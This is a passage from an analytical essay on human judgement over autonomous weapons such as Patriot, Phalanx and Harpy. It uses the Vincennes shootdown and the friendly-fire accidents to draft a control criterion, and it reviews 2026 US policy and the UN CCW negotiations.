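But the human role has also grown in some systems. After the accidents of 2003, the Army gave Patriot crews a separate control for consenting to fire. Later versions of Phalanx let operators identify boats by sight, and buyers of the Super aEgis II sentry gun asked for a password before it could shoot. The argument also doesn't show that a standard is bad by explaining how it arose, since automatic fire at incoming mortar shells, for example, may be normal because it works.

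A third view is that putting a person in the loop can make results worse. Two accidents support this view. The *Yugiri*'s Phalanx was under manual control, and the *Vincennes*'s crew misread correct data from their computers.

The view is correct, but neither case shows that automatic fire would have been safer. Phalanx has no IFF and might also have shot down the aircraft towing the *Yugiri*'s target in automatic mode. The crew of the *Vincennes* used its computers to track the airliner but not to decide whether to attack it.

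People also prevented mistakes, as when Patriot officers reportedly did not fire at what appeared to be missiles in 2003. The accident record leaves out most such successes, so it probably makes human involvement look less useful than it is. No one has enough data to tell whether people have prevented more wrong attacks than they have caused.

### Drafting a criterion

A simple rule is a good place to start:

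> *Version 1.* A person must approve each attack before the weapon fires.

A rule that a person must approve each target would be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. It would ban Phalanx's automatic mode, even against a missile over an empty sea, and would ban the original Harpy entirely. Yet the USS *Vincennes*'s shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 would comply, because the ship's captain turned the firing key himself.

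The *Vincennes* suggests adding a check:

> *Version 2.* A person must approve each attack after checking the target against a source that couldn't be wrong for the same reason.

The last words are necessary because people can mistake repetition for confirmation. For example, the *Vincennes*'s headquarters approved the launch based only on the ship's own report.

Version 2 forbids the launch at the airliner. The main reason for calling it an F-14 was an IFF reply, while its altitude came from the ship's radar, so someone could have used the altitude as a separate check. The altitude would have shown that the aircraft wasn't diving at the ship, contrary to the most alarming report the captain had heard. It wouldn't have proved that the aircraft was an airliner, because an F-14 can climb too.

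Version 2 still forbids every automatic use of Phalanx and every use of the Harpy. To allow some of them, the rule has to accept judgement in advance:

> *Version 3.* A person must either check the individual target, as in Version 2, or approve a type of target in advance for a limited area and time, with current grounds to believe that nothing else there will match the target profile.

Under this criterion, a captain could switch Phalanx to automatic for ten minutes during a missile attack if he knew that no friendly aircraft would come near, but he couldn't leave it in automatic all day under a busy flight path. The *Vincennes* couldn't have skipped the check this way. Under its local instructions, every aircraft from Iran was an assumed enemy, but airliners regularly flew from the same airport.

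*Jarrett* exposes a gap. The *Missouri* didn't match Phalanx's target profile. It was hit because it was near something that did. The Harpy has the same problem if it correctly finds a radar beside a school. The advance approval therefore has to cover the surroundings:

> *Version 4.* Version 3 applies, and the person must also have current grounds to believe that an attack anywhere in the area would not cause excessive harm to people or objects nearby.

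The word "excessive" follows the law, which allows some civilian harm unless it is excessive compared with the military advantage. A drafter could rule out any expected civilian harm, but would need an ethical premise to justify doing so. Harm to the commander's own forces needs a separate limit because this legal test protects civilians.

| Version | Phalanx in automatic mode | *Vincennes* | Harpy |
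|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve each attack | Forbids all use | Permits the launch | Forbids all use |
| 2. Add an independent check | Forbids all use | Forbids the launch | Forbids all use |
| 3. Allow approval in advance | Permits use in a clear sky, even with a ship in the line of fire | Forbids the launch | Permits use if only enemy radars will match, even beside a school |
| 4. Include the surroundings | Permits use in a clear sky with no ship in the line of fire | Forbids the launch | Permits a short search of an area the commander knows well |

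#### How long an approval should last

"Current grounds" needs a time limit, and a simple formula can help set it. Suppose that the area is clear at launch, that protected objects enter it at a rate of a per hour, and that the weapon mistakes a share f of them for targets. For small risks, the longest acceptable search is roughly

t = R / (a × f)

where R is the risk of a wrong attack that the rule accepts. If one object arrives every two hours, the weapon mistakes 5% of them, and the rule accepts a 1% risk, t is 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.05) = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes.

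A nine-hour search under the same conditions has about a 20% risk. The risk would fall to 1% if the weapon mistook only about one object in 450 for a target. The Harpy may be that accurate, since few civilian transmitters resemble an air defence radar, but no public data confirm it. Test data could supply f and local traffic data could supply a, but officials would have to choose and defend the acceptable risk.

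#### Emergencies and the commander's duties

Version 4 is still too strict in an emergency. A crew may have a missile coming at them and no second source to check. The rule could excuse them from the check if it would take longer than the time they have left. This exception wouldn't have covered the *Vincennes*'s captain, because reading the altitude took only a glance.

The crew that shot down the Tornado probably could have met this criterion, since they had little else to check once headquarters didn't answer. Excusing them seems fair, but it would leave friendly aircraft unprotected. Responsibility should fall on the commanders who left a battery free to fire near a friendly flight path without working communications or the shared IFF codes. The criterion would therefore also need to require commanders to give a crew a way to check targets before permitting it to fire.

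This rule would be hard to enforce without records, because an investigator has to find out what someone knew at the time. A practical version would require crews and commanders to record who approved an attack, what area and period the approval covered, and what information they relied on.

### Changes to the American rules in 2026

The 2023 directive may already have been replaced, or may be soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. Just Security described the update as pending in July. The deadline passed in September, but it is unconfirmed whether a new version exists.

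The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It doesn't mention human judgement over the use of force. An update based only on its wording could keep the ability to stop a weapon but weaken the requirement for human judgement before the weapon is used.

Signs of such a change had already appeared. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that a Pentagon memo from January had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement. The word "apparently" is important because, five months later, the White House still treated the directive as the policy to update.

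The Senate Armed Services Committee added the standard to its draft of the annual defence bill in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, fail-safe manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic used to select targets. It also encourages the Pentagon to make the most of these technologies.

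The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could be the draft's most useful part for anyone studying human judgement, especially if it also recorded ordinary operations.

The draft relies on the Pentagon's testing office to make sure weapons work as expected, but the proposed defence budget would cut that office's funding by two thirds. Written rules also don't guarantee compliance. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that AI projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines.

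### The UN negotiations

In its 2023 report, the UN expert group agreed on some factors that resemble the limits in Version 4. It concluded that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and give operators suitable training and instructions. These factors are more specific than guiding principle (c), but they contain no thresholds, so a state could limit a search to nine hours or nine minutes and claim to have followed them.

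The group has since worked on a longer text. A 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with the one many other states prefer. Some governments already mix the two terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, reports that British policy requires "appropriate human oversight" in one document and describes meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement" in another. Agreement on such a phrase would be diplomatic progress, but crews would still need to know what to check and when to hold fire.

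In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a review conference, where they had to decide what the group should do next. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two proposals made beforehand. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of talks each year and a draft protocol by 2028.

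On 21 November, the conference told the group to develop an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028 and postponed the decision on whether it would be binding, according to JURIST, a legal news service. This is weaker than asking for a protocol, which would be a binding addition to the convention, because an instrument could also be a set of voluntary guidelines.

JURIST describes the main positions as follows:

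- **The United States** preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.
- **Russia** argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and raised procedural objections. It has also said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.
- **The seven states** sought a binding protocol. Most participating governments shared their view that the existing laws of war weren't designed for automated targeting decisions.
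- **The ICRC** regretted that the conference hadn't agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control.

The United States has detailed rules of its own and objects mainly to binding international ones, so it might accept many of the same criteria as guidance. Russia's argument leaves less reason to write new criteria at all. The Patriot and *Vincennes* crews acted under legal and military rules but still lacked specific instructions on what to check, which counts against relying on general law alone. But these cases don't show that the instructions have to come from a treaty.

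Support for a treaty is broad but hard to measure. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 supporters in its headline, but JURIST describes the same 98 as supporting a treaty or being open to negotiating one. A government willing to negotiate may still reject the result. Løvold reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October.

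The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called it watered down. Both descriptions are fair, since the group now has a deadline for a text but no commitment to make it law. The convention decides by consensus, so the United States or Russia could still block a binding protocol after the group finishes drafting.
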